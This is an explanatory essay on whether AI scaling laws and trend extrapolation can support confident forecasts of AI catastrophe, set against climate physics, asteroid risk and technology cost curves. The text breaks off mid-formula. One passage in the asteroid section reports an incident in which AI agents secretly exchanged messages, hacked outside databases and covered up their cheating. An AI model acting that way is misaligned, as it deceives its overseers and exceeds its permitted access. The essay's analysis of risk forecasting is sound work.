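# Scaling laws and trend extrapolation in place of physical models for AI risk

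## What gives climate projections their confidence, and what AI forecasters have instead

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate an AI model's size and the computing used to train it to how accurately it predicts. Researchers use them to forecast AI progress, along with a few other measured trends, such as growth in the computing that developers use for their largest models and in the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control, often rely on these trends because no accepted theory lets them calculate what a future model will be able to do.

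Climate researchers, like AI forecasters, warn of harm that has mostly not happened yet, and they have high confidence in many of their warnings. They can identify the physical processes that cause warming and calculate roughly how much warming those processes should produce. AI forecasters rely on trends instead, and the dispute is over whether those trends can support predictions as physical models do or only describe the past.

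A process model derives an outcome from the mechanisms that produce it. A descriptive fit is a curve chosen because it matches past data, with no account of why the data take that shape. Extrapolation means using a fitted relation outside the range of the data behind it. Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line through fifty years of global temperatures and extends it to 2100. The line may turn out to be close, but it doesn't include carbon dioxide as a variable, so its projection is the same whether the world stops burning fossil fuels tomorrow or burns twice as much. A process model is valuable mainly because its projections differ between these two cases. In practice the two kinds mix, and climate models contain a good deal of fitting.

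### How the IPCC rates a finding

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two standard scales to express certainty, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Confidence is a judgment about how well founded a finding is, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. It has five levels, from very low to very high, and the guidance warns against reading it as a probability. Likelihood is a probability range with a fixed name: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

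Mechanistic understanding comes first in the list of evidence types, followed by theory, data, models and expert judgment, but the rules do not require it. Evidence counts as most robust when several independent, good-quality lines of it agree, so in principle a finding could earn high confidence from data alone. However, where the processes that determine a quantity are poorly known or cannot be measured, authors should assign no confidence level, not even a low one, and report only how much evidence and agreement there is. As understanding improves, they may give the sign of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability.

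Under these rules, an author who gives a probability without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence in it. Stating only that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore be a strong claim about the quality of the reasoning, even if the number came from a survey of experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of a system, and that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

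The IPCC's assessments of clouds show how understanding a physical process can raise confidence. Low clouds over the subtropical oceans reflect sunlight, so if warming thins them, the planet warms further. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC could not determine whether these clouds amplify or dampen warming, and gave the effect low confidence. In the Sixth, in 2021, it concluded with high confidence that they amplify it. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues explain the change in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of that report. Researchers had separated two opposing effects. A warmer sea surface draws more dry air into the cloud tops and thins the clouds, while a stronger layer of warm air above them helps to preserve them. The researchers then measured both effects in the seasonal and year-to-year record, and checked the result against fine-grained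 simulations of individual clouds.

Climate models consistently show clouds over land shrinking as the land dries, and there is a plausible reason for it. But observations do not yet support the size of the effect, so it is rated low confidence despite the agreement among models.

In the same chapter, the IPCC declined to use a correlation that would have narrowed one estimate of future warming by 14%. Climate models in which carbon dioxide traps more heat also tend to have feedbacks that damp warming more. Forster and colleagues left this correlation out because nobody had established a robust physical mechanism behind it. They also require a physical reason before accepting a statistical relationship between something observable today and a model's long-run warming, because, they note, thousands of such relationships will pass a significance test by chance in a large set of models.

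### Working out the warming from doubled carbon dioxide

The core of the climate case fits in one equation for the planet's energy budget:

N = F + αT

F is the forcing, the extra energy that a change such as added carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. T is the rise in average surface temperature. The feedback parameter, α, is the change in the energy budget for each degree of warming, and it is negative because a warmer planet loses more heat to space. N is the remaining imbalance. The planet warms until N reaches zero, at which point T = −F/α. When F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, this value of T is the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which leaves out the slow response of the ice sheets.

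F is the radiative forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Calculations from spectroscopic data, which record the wavelengths the gas absorbs, give 3.75 watts per square metre. Quick adjustments in the atmosphere add about 5%, which brings the assessed value to 3.93, give or take 0.47.

A warmer planet radiates more heat to space even if nothing else about it changes, which climate scientists call the Planck response. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. A rough calculation from that law gives a response of −3.3 watts per square metre per degree of warming, and more careful work gives −3.22. Dividing the forcing from doubled CO2, 3.93 watts per square metre, by 3.22 gives about 1.2°C of warming.

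But warming changes other things. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and sea ice melt, uncovering darker ground and water, and clouds change too. Forster and colleagues assess each of these effects separately, using satellite records, theory and models. The feedback values below are theirs, and the running totals and the warming are calculated from their figures.

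| Process added | Feedback (W/m² per °C) | Running total for α | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response alone | −3.22 | −3.22 | 1.2°C |
| Water vapour and the temperature profile of the air | +1.30 | −1.92 | 2.0°C |
| Snow, ice and other surface reflection | +0.35 | −1.57 | 2.5°C |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −1.15 | 3.4°C |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −1.16 | 3.4°C |

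The order of the rows affects how much warming each one seems to add, so the 0.9°C step for clouds does not measure the effect of clouds alone. The order does not affect the total.

Process understanding alone gives a very likely range of 2.1°C to 7.7°C around the 3.4°C estimate. The range is lopsided because α is in the denominator, so warming rises faster and faster as α approaches zero. At the weak end of its very likely range, α is −0.51, and dividing 3.93 by 0.51 gives 7.7°C. The physics is enough to establish that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet and that feedbacks push the warming well above 1.2°C, but it does not by itself rule out very high warming.

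Much of the narrowing comes from three other kinds of evidence. Measured warming since the nineteenth century makes anything below 1.8°C very unlikely. Reconstructions of past climates, such as the last ice age and the warm Pliocene about three million years ago, put the figure likely below 4.5°C. Relationships across models between observed temperature change and long-run warming give a very likely range of 1.5°C to 5°C. Combined with the process estimate, this evidence gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Forster and colleagues have high confidence in the best estimate and the lower bounds, but only medium confidence in the 5°C upper bound.

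A 1979 assessment estimated that doubling atmospheric CO2 would eventually warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. More than thirty years later, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report still gave the same range as likely. Scientists understood the mechanism throughout that time but could not make the estimate much more precise.

People have also underestimated long-run warming by assuming from the observed record that the feedbacks of the past century would persist. Warming so far has been strongest in parts of the tropical ocean where it produces clouds and heat loss that damp further warming. Researchers expect the pattern to shift over the coming centuries towards regions where the damping is weaker. For this reason the Sixth Assessment Report, unlike the Fifth, does not treat the historical record alone as enough to set an upper limit on long-run warming.

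### How much of a climate model is physics

A full climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and solves the equations of fluid motion step by step through time. Many clouds are far smaller than the cells, and even an American model with cells about three kilometres across, which ran on the world's fastest supercomputer in 2022, could not represent them directly. Tapio Schneider, a climate physicist at Caltech, estimates in Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* that simulating low clouds would take something like 100 billion times the available computing power.

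Climate modellers add terms that stand in for the average effect of clouds, a practice called parameterisation, and adjust those terms until the model reproduces past data. Those data are patchy, so modellers fill the gaps with judgment. "You have to guess a little bit," says George Matheou, who studies clouds at the University of Connecticut. More than half of the variation between models' predictions comes from how they represent clouds, and an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover can shift the projected warming by several degrees.

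Matching the past is a weaker test than it sounds, because both high-sensitivity and low-sensitivity models reproduce the warming since the nineteenth century. Forster and colleagues think this is partly because a model with too much warming from carbon dioxide can also have too much cooling from aerosols, the fine particles that pollution puts into the air, and the two errors cancel. However, aerosol cooling has changed less since the 1970s, and over that period the high-sensitivity models mostly warm more than the planet did. The few of them that modellers have run for ancient climates also fail to match the reconstructed temperatures.

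Despite decades of improvements in resolution and cloud schemes, estimates of climate sensitivity vary more across the latest generation of models than across the previous one. In response, the IPCC stopped using the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. Models still contribute to its separate lines of evidence, but its assessment is not an average of their results.

Successful predictions are another source of confidence. Shaw and Stevens's *Predicting climate change* lists several that modellers made decades before anyone could observe the effects. In 1967 Manabe and Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper atmosphere. Later models from the same school showed the Arctic warming most and the land warming more than the ocean. These models were simple and represented clouds crudely, and the 1967 result was sensitive to assumptions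 about moisture and cloud, but the large-scale pattern held.

Regional predictions have done worse. Heat waves in western Europe have intensified at 3.5 to 4 times the rate of global warming, a trend the models do not capture. Observed humidity trends in the American Southwest also differ from what the physics-based models predict. Shaw and Stevens point out that researchers have quantified the uncertainty of regional predictions but never calibrated those estimates against observations. High confidence therefore applies mainly to global projections.

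Machine learning has recently started a debate in climate science over process models and statistical fits. Neural networks trained on decades of weather records now make forecasts that are roughly 10% more accurate than physics-based ones, according to Quanta Magazine. In *¡AI Caramba!*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2024) describes such systems as large regressions. They do well at weather because tomorrow's weather nearly always resembles something in the training record, but a climate with far more carbon dioxide does not. The weather networks he discusses take no greenhouse gases as input, so they have no climate sensitivity. He argues that adding the input would not help much, because the record covers only a narrow range of forcing.

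His case is strong for the systems he names, but it does not show that a fit must fail outside its range. Shaw and Stevens show that one learned emulator tracks the southwestern humidity trend better than the physics-based models do. Researchers are still testing whether it gets the right answer for the right reason.

### The quantities behind AI forecasts

AI forecasters work with four main terms.

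Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long training lasts.

Loss is the average error of a model's predictions. A language model predicts the next piece of text, so its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the words that actually follow. People don't train or buy language models for a low loss in itself.

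A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its training compute. In a simple power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Researchers fit the curve on smaller models and extend it to larger ones.

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Evaluators measure a task's length by how long a skilled human takes, and they estimate the horizon from results on many tasks of different lengths. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the system itself finishes. Forecasters usually describe the trend in time horizons by its doubling time, the time the horizon takes to double.

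### The two chains side by side

A claim that emissions will cause damage passes through several steps, and so does a claim that spending on AI will cause a catastrophe.

| Climate | What supports the step to the next row | AI | What supports the step to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Measured concentrations, carbon-cycle models and the absorption of radiation by known gases | Spending on compute | Chip prices, chip speeds and the length of training runs |
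| Forcing | The energy balance, with separately assessed feedbacks, plus historical and ancient climates | Training compute | Scaling laws for loss; fitted trends in test scores and time horizons |
| Warming | Studies of particular impacts; weaker where regional climate matters | Capability | Arguments and scenarios, with no record of past catastrophes to fit |
| Damage | | Harm | |

The two chains are similar in the top row. Calculating how many arithmetic operations a budget will buy is close to accounting, and if anything simpler than tracking carbon through oceans and forests.

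Climate projections and AI forecasts differ in the second row. To get from forcing to warming, climate scientists assemble α from separately measured pieces: water vapour from satellites, reflection from snow and ice records, and cloud behaviour from cloud observations. The sum broadly agrees with the historical record and the ice ages, which is informative because it could have disagreed. The exponent in a scaling law is fitted to the same kind of loss measurements that the law then extrapolates. The law may extrapolate very well, and a long record of successful extrapolation would be a kind of evidence that the IPCC's rules recognise. But without separately measured components, forecasters have no independent way to notice that something behind the trend is about to change.

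Both chains weaken in the third row, the AI chain more so. Climate damage depends on regional changes that the models handle unevenly, but people have seen heat waves and floods do harm. There is no series of AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. Even with a perfect trend for capability, a forecaster would need some other kind of argument to connect capability to mass death or loss of control.

The chains also differ in how they begin. The IPCC starts from emissions scenarios rather than predictions of emissions. Jones and Young, in a guide to reading IPCC reports, define scenarios as plausible descriptions of how the future may develop, built on a consistent set of assumptions. Shaw and Stevens show the choice of scenario as a separate source of uncertainty, apart from model error and the natural variability of the climate. A projection therefore has the form "if emissions follow this path,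 warming will fall in this range", and scientists can be confident in this conditional statement without knowing what governments will do. Under the 2010 guidance, IPCC authors should rate cause and effect separately when one finding depends on another, and they may assign high certainty to a conditional outcome even when the cause is uncertain.

AI forecasts often extend the spending trend as well, and so predict what companies and investors will choose to do. A forecaster could instead say what a model with a hundred times more training compute would be able to do, without predicting whether anyone will build it. This would remove economics and politics from the claim, leaving it to rest on the step from compute to capability. So far, AI forecasters have only a fitted curve for that step, whereas climate scientists have an energy balance for the corresponding step in their projections.

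## The view that AI trends are descriptive fits and cannot support high confidence

Some critics conclude that nobody can have high confidence in forecasts of AI catastrophe, because these forecasts rest on fitted curves and personal judgment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued this in detail in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. They republished it in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because such estimates had become prominent in public debate and, in their view, were no more rigorous than before. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%.

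### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction, by deduction, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

An inductive estimate comes from the record of similar events. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and the choice might shift the estimate by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

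A deductive estimate comes from a model of how something works. For example, the chance of a poker hand can be calculated from the make-up of the deck, without records of past games. Several researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. But they have to guess both how much computation a brain does and whether the comparison is valid, and the result doesn't address loss of control.

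Subjective estimates of AI risk vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an upper quartile of 1% and a lower quartile too close to zero to read off the chart. Few people changed their minds. The participants' written reasons contained little quantitative modelling, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed.

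The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks predictions vary this much because "we are clueless" (The Irish Times, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her first claim.

People normally judge forecasters by their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for very small risks, and they support the claim with a calculation. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so errs only on the rarest 1% of events, by less than one percentage point. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts, their average scores differ by on the order of 0.01², but the scores vary far more than that by chance. If the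 two answer different sets of questions, it takes roughly 100 million forecasts before the better forecaster is 95% likely to have the higher score.

That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the figure falls to about 100,000 with the other assumptions unchanged. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, it falls to roughly a thousand. So evaluators could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks if they asked enough questions about rare events. But the argument is still right that a good record on unlikely bankruptcies or floods would be weak evidence of skill at predicting an AI catastrophe.

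### The asteroid comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception to their scepticism, for asteroid impacts. Scientists can estimate the chance of an impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, although nobody has observed one.

They start from thousands of recorded small impacts and work out how often impacts of each size occur. Small impacts are common and large ones rare. In a simple version, the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E is

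N(E) = a × E^(−b)

where a and b come from fitting the curve to the observations. Extending the curve gives the frequency of impacts much larger than any in the record. Scientists then need to know how large is large enough. Using data from nuclear weapons tests and some physical assumptions, they calculate the energy that would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and collapse world agriculture. Putting that energy into the formula gives the frequency of catastrophic impacts.

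The numbers in this example are made up. If impacts of at least one megaton came once a century, b were 1, and the threshold for catastrophe were 100,000 megatons, a catastrophic impact would come about once in ten million years, a chance of 1 in 100,000 per century. If b were 0.9, the chance would be about three times higher.

The asteroid estimate is therefore partly a long extrapolation from a descriptive fit. It is credible because of several other things that AI estimates lack.

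| What the asteroid estimate has | The position for AI |
|---|---|
| Thousands of recorded small events of the same kind as the large one | Some recorded incidents, but no agreed way to treat one as a small version of losing control |
| A curve that relates the size of an event to its frequency | Curves that relate compute to loss, or date to task length, but not size of harm to frequency |
| A catastrophe threshold calculated from tests and physics | No known amount of compute, test score or task length at which catastrophe becomes likely |
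| A physical process that does not respond to investment or laws | Progress that depends on companies, investors and governments |

Asteroid estimates also improve with observation. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, so the 2% reflected imprecise measurement, and further measurements settled the question. They call a risk "speculative" when, as with YR4, research might show that its true value is zero, and they put catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results) in this category. But astronomers knew which measurements to make for YR4, and nobody has identified an equivalent set for misalignment.

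A forecaster could try to fill in the first two rows of the table by ranking AI incidents by damage and extending the curve to catastrophic ones, but this is harder to justify for AI than for asteroids. Small and large asteroids strike through the same physical process year after year, while next year's AI incidents will involve different systems and different safeguards. Some incidents are already serious. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents secretly exchanged messages, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. It is unclear whether a system that escapes human control for good would be a larger version of these incidents or a different kind of event.

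A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out another difference. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a world with no effort to cut emissions. AI has no natural equivalent, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. It is therefore unclear what a probability of AI catastrophe assumes about precautions.

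### From the trends to the catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress much more readily than forecasts of extinction. They think forecasters can usefully predict test scores and economic effects, because such events happen often enough to measure forecasting skill. In 2024 they accepted a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AI a 96% chance of matching people on certain graduate-level exams before 2040. They objected only to treating that result as evidence of anything as broad as human-level intelligence. A critic who rejects high confidence in a catastrophe therefore has to explain why good forecasts of progress do not lead to good forecasts of disaster.

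This is partly because a fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop holding. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by 96 experts, that scaling laws come "from empirical observations, not from inviolable principles". There is no mathematical guarantee that they hold beyond the range of the data, and some rest on limited data. The same passage also gives reasons to trust them. They have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute, researchers have proposed theories to explain them, and nobody has scientifically established that they are breaking down. Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so its wording is not fully independent support for their view.

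The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". It is more favourable to them than the previous edition in one respect, because it treats their persistence across six orders of magnitude of model size as a sign that they reflect something fundamental about how neural networks learn. It is also more explicit that they predict technical measures rather than usefulness. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

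Climate models, with their fitted cloud terms, do not come with a mathematical guarantee either, so the lack of one does not by itself show that scaling laws deserve low confidence. The more specific worry is that the early part of a trend does not show whether it will last. The 2026 edition includes four scenarios for AI in 2030, from a stall to an acceleration, and compares each with an earlier technology. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while the computing power of chips kept doubling about every two years for five decades.

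The trends also depend on human decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew about fourfold a year from 2010, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew only 1.35-fold a year. Higher spending accounted for most of the difference. By the 2026 edition, the largest training runs cost around $500 million in computing alone, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back sharply, and no one could predict this from the past curve alone. A claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by a certain date therefore depends on future spending, while a conditional claim about what a given amount of compute would produce does not.

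The more serious gap is that none of the fitted AI curves includes catastrophe. Extending the asteroid curve from small impacts eventually reaches catastrophic ones, but extending the AI curves only predicts larger training runs, lower losses or longer tasks. A forecaster has to estimate separately how likely these are to lead to catastrophe, and that estimate can matter far more than the trends. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the trends will produce a system with certain abilities, but can only place the chance that it then causes a catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%. The overall chance is between 0.09% and 18%. Complete certainty about the trends would only change that range to between 0.1% and 20%.

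Scaling laws predict loss, which differs from the abilities people care about. In their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new abilities have so far arrived with scale but follow no law that would justify expecting this to continue indefinitely.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) discusses a scenario of AI development up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but says that most of his predictions about its social effects were wrong even in direction, which he has conceded. One person's record is weak evidence, and half of it favours people who trust forecasts of capability. But it fits the guide's explanation that AI causes harm mainly once someone puts a system to use, and that companies, regulators and users can intervene at many points before then.

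This explanation is weaker for deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers do not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attackers and defenders and on society's ability to strengthen its defences. Forecasters have no fitted curve for that balance either.

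### Replies

Some forecasters defend putting probabilities on unprecedented events, partly because the alternative is vague language. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary. This seems to imply that the risk is low, but without a number readers cannot tell how low.

Probabilities also limit how far people can change their minds, which makes disagreements easier to test. The chance of a catastrophe after a warning event cannot be higher than its earlier chance divided by the chance of the warning event. Suppose a sceptic puts AI catastrophe at one in a million and an AI-enabled attack that shuts down a national power grid at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic can move to one in ten thousand at most. A more worried person who starts with catastrophe at 10% and the attack at 80% can move to 12.5% at most. If either would want to move further, their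 original numbers were wrong. This test needs no reference class for the catastrophe, but it only checks consistency, and consistent numbers can still be badly wrong.

Defenders also point to cases where forecasters did well on events that seemed hard to predict. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it began, when some commentators still ruled it out. This shows that people can forecast a major event without a formal model. But these forecasters had many past invasions to draw on, could see troops gathering at the border, and got an answer within weeks, none of which is true for AI catastrophe.

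Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the general case for forecasting. In the 2026 republication they limit their objection to existential risk from AI, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that makes predictions about AI. The remaining disagreement is over how much a good record of predicting AI progress should count when judging its risks. Defenders argue that someone who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI deserves less trust when they dismiss its dangers. That seems right for claims about what AI systems will be able to do, but predicting test scores accurately is much weaker evidence that someone can predict whether people would lose control of a system that passes the tests.

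The same uncertainty applies to arguments against restricting AI. Another reader of the 2024 essay asked how its writers could be confident that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. They answered that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify it, so high estimates need more scrutiny than low ones. This principle is about when governments may act and gives no reason to think that a catastrophe is unlikely. Derek Thompson, whose criticism Kapoor and Narayanan answer in the May 2026 essay, argues that AI is unusual because its dangers surprise even its developers. He concludes that governments should stop companies from selling systems that are too dangerous.

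## The view that a regular trend can support confidence without a known mechanism

Other forecasters agree that the AI curves are fits to data but trust them anyway. They argue that a relation that has held over an enormous range will probably hold somewhat further, and that people have often made good use of a law long before anyone could explain it.

Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues published the first detailed scaling laws for language models in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that some of its trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range. Kaplan and his colleagues did not derive these trends from a theory. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whatever its molecules are, and hoped that someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics".

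Robert Boyle's measurements in the 1660s showed that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. People relied on this law for well over a century before most physicists accepted its explanation, that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules. But a gas departs from the law at high pressure, or close to the temperature at which it turns liquid. Experimenters learned this by measuring, since nobody could have worked out from Boyle's formula alone where it would fail. Van der Waals explained the departures in 1873 by assuming that molecules take up space and attract one another.

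Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 paper, relies on the same kind of record. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he grants that the exponential growth in AI abilities may not continue, but points to a decade of evidence for it. If it does continue, he expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that extra computing and more efficient algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year. He found it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

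Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, associate both men with a camp they call "scaling maximalists". They give several reasons for taking extrapolation seriously: it starts from observable data, similar methods did reasonably well on Moore's law, scaling laws have been surprisingly consistent, and several independent trends can confirm or contradict one another. They add that the method assumes continuity, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. Language models, one of them Anthropic's, drafted most of the survey's text, which the RAND researchers then checked and revised. The survey is a useful guide to the arguments but a weak independent endorsement of them.

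Training compute, test scores and time horizons are less independent than they look, because they all describe the same models, which a few companies built with rapidly growing budgets. If investors lost interest, growth in all three would probably slow. Their agreement therefore makes it unlikely that one badly designed test produced the whole pattern, but it is little evidence of whether their common cause will last.

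### What cost curves can predict

Economists and physicists have tested this kind of forecasting on technologies where the outcome is already known. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, energy and computer hardware, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used them to compare six formulas that other researchers had proposed. The two best known are

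Moore's law: C = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: C = B × x^(−w)

where C is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. Moore's original observation was about transistors on a chip, and this is the general form, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's version, which he proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

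Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each one only to the data available at a past date, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, regularly enough that the researchers could predict their size. One formula, which combined learning from production with progress over time, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

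Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tied because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production grows at a constant rate g each year, the year determines total production and the two laws are equivalent, with w = m/g. For example, if costs fall by about 10% a year while total production grows at a continuous rate of 30%, either law fits, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about a fifth. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from either one alone.

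AI forecasting has the same ambiguity. A forecaster can plot AI abilities against the date or against training compute, and both plots show steady progress because compute has grown so steadily. If spending slowed, extending the plot against the date would predict progress at the same rate, while extending the plot against compute would predict slower progress. Past data can't show which forecast would be right because there has been no long slowdown.

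Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year it moves by a steady amount plus a random jolt, and the jolts accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes in cost, the expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's yearly noise, is

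(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from future shocks, which more data cannot remove. The other, τ²/m, comes from error in estimating the slope. For a technology with the yearly noise of solar panels, about 15%, a forecaster looking ten years ahead should expect to miss by a factor of about three with five yearly changes to work from, and by a factor of less than two with twenty. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so uncertainty about the slope becomes the larger source of error once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back.

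Farmer and Lafond made 8,212 hindcasts from their data. Their model described the forecast errors well once it allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. They used it to estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They did not try to explain why any technology was improving, and sudden changes of trend in the data were neither large enough nor common enough to spoil the forecasts.

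However, they started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Nuclear power, crude oil and petrol were among the 13 they left out. They applied the filter to each complete series, which a forecaster at the beginning would not have had. Solar cells and nuclear power both came into practical use in the 1950s. By 2013 solar panels cost about 2,330 times less per watt than they had then, while nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive over the period of the study. Their results are good evidence that a technology with an established record of improvement tends to keep improving, but don't show that a forecaster can pick out such a technology early.

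AI has been improving for long enough to pass the filter, but technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, and speed and volatility were closely related. DNA sequencing improved fastest and had the largest year-to-year fluctuations. If AI follows the same pattern, its fast pace is a reason to put wider error bars on forecasts.

### Solar costs and the energy models

Trend forecasting's best-known success was to outperform the integrated assessment models that governments and the IPCC use to study the energy transition. These models represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together, with a good deal of engineering detail. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 of these models' projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The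 projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost fell by about 15% a year.

Over ten years, a decline of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, 6% a year cuts it by 46%, and 15% a year cuts it by about 80%. Farmer and Lafond put the long-run decline for panels at roughly 10% a year since 1980, which would have given a 65% cut. The comparison is rough because panels are only one part of a solar system, but the simple trend was much closer to the 80% cut, even though it was too low.

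This is weaker evidence against process models in general than it may seem. The energy models had detailed mechanisms for many things, but not for how manufacturers make solar cells cheaper. Modellers guessed future solar costs, the quantity that mattered most, and entered them by hand. They often set a floor on costs and a ceiling on how quickly countries could install panels, but costs fell below the floor and installation exceeded the ceiling. The cost forecasters did better because they extrapolated from past solar costs. Experts made the opposite mistake about nuclear power, and Farmer and Lafond note that cost forecasts in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

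### Earthquakes and the size of faults

Seismologists have relied on an unexplained regularity since the 1940s. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that

log₁₀ N = a − bM

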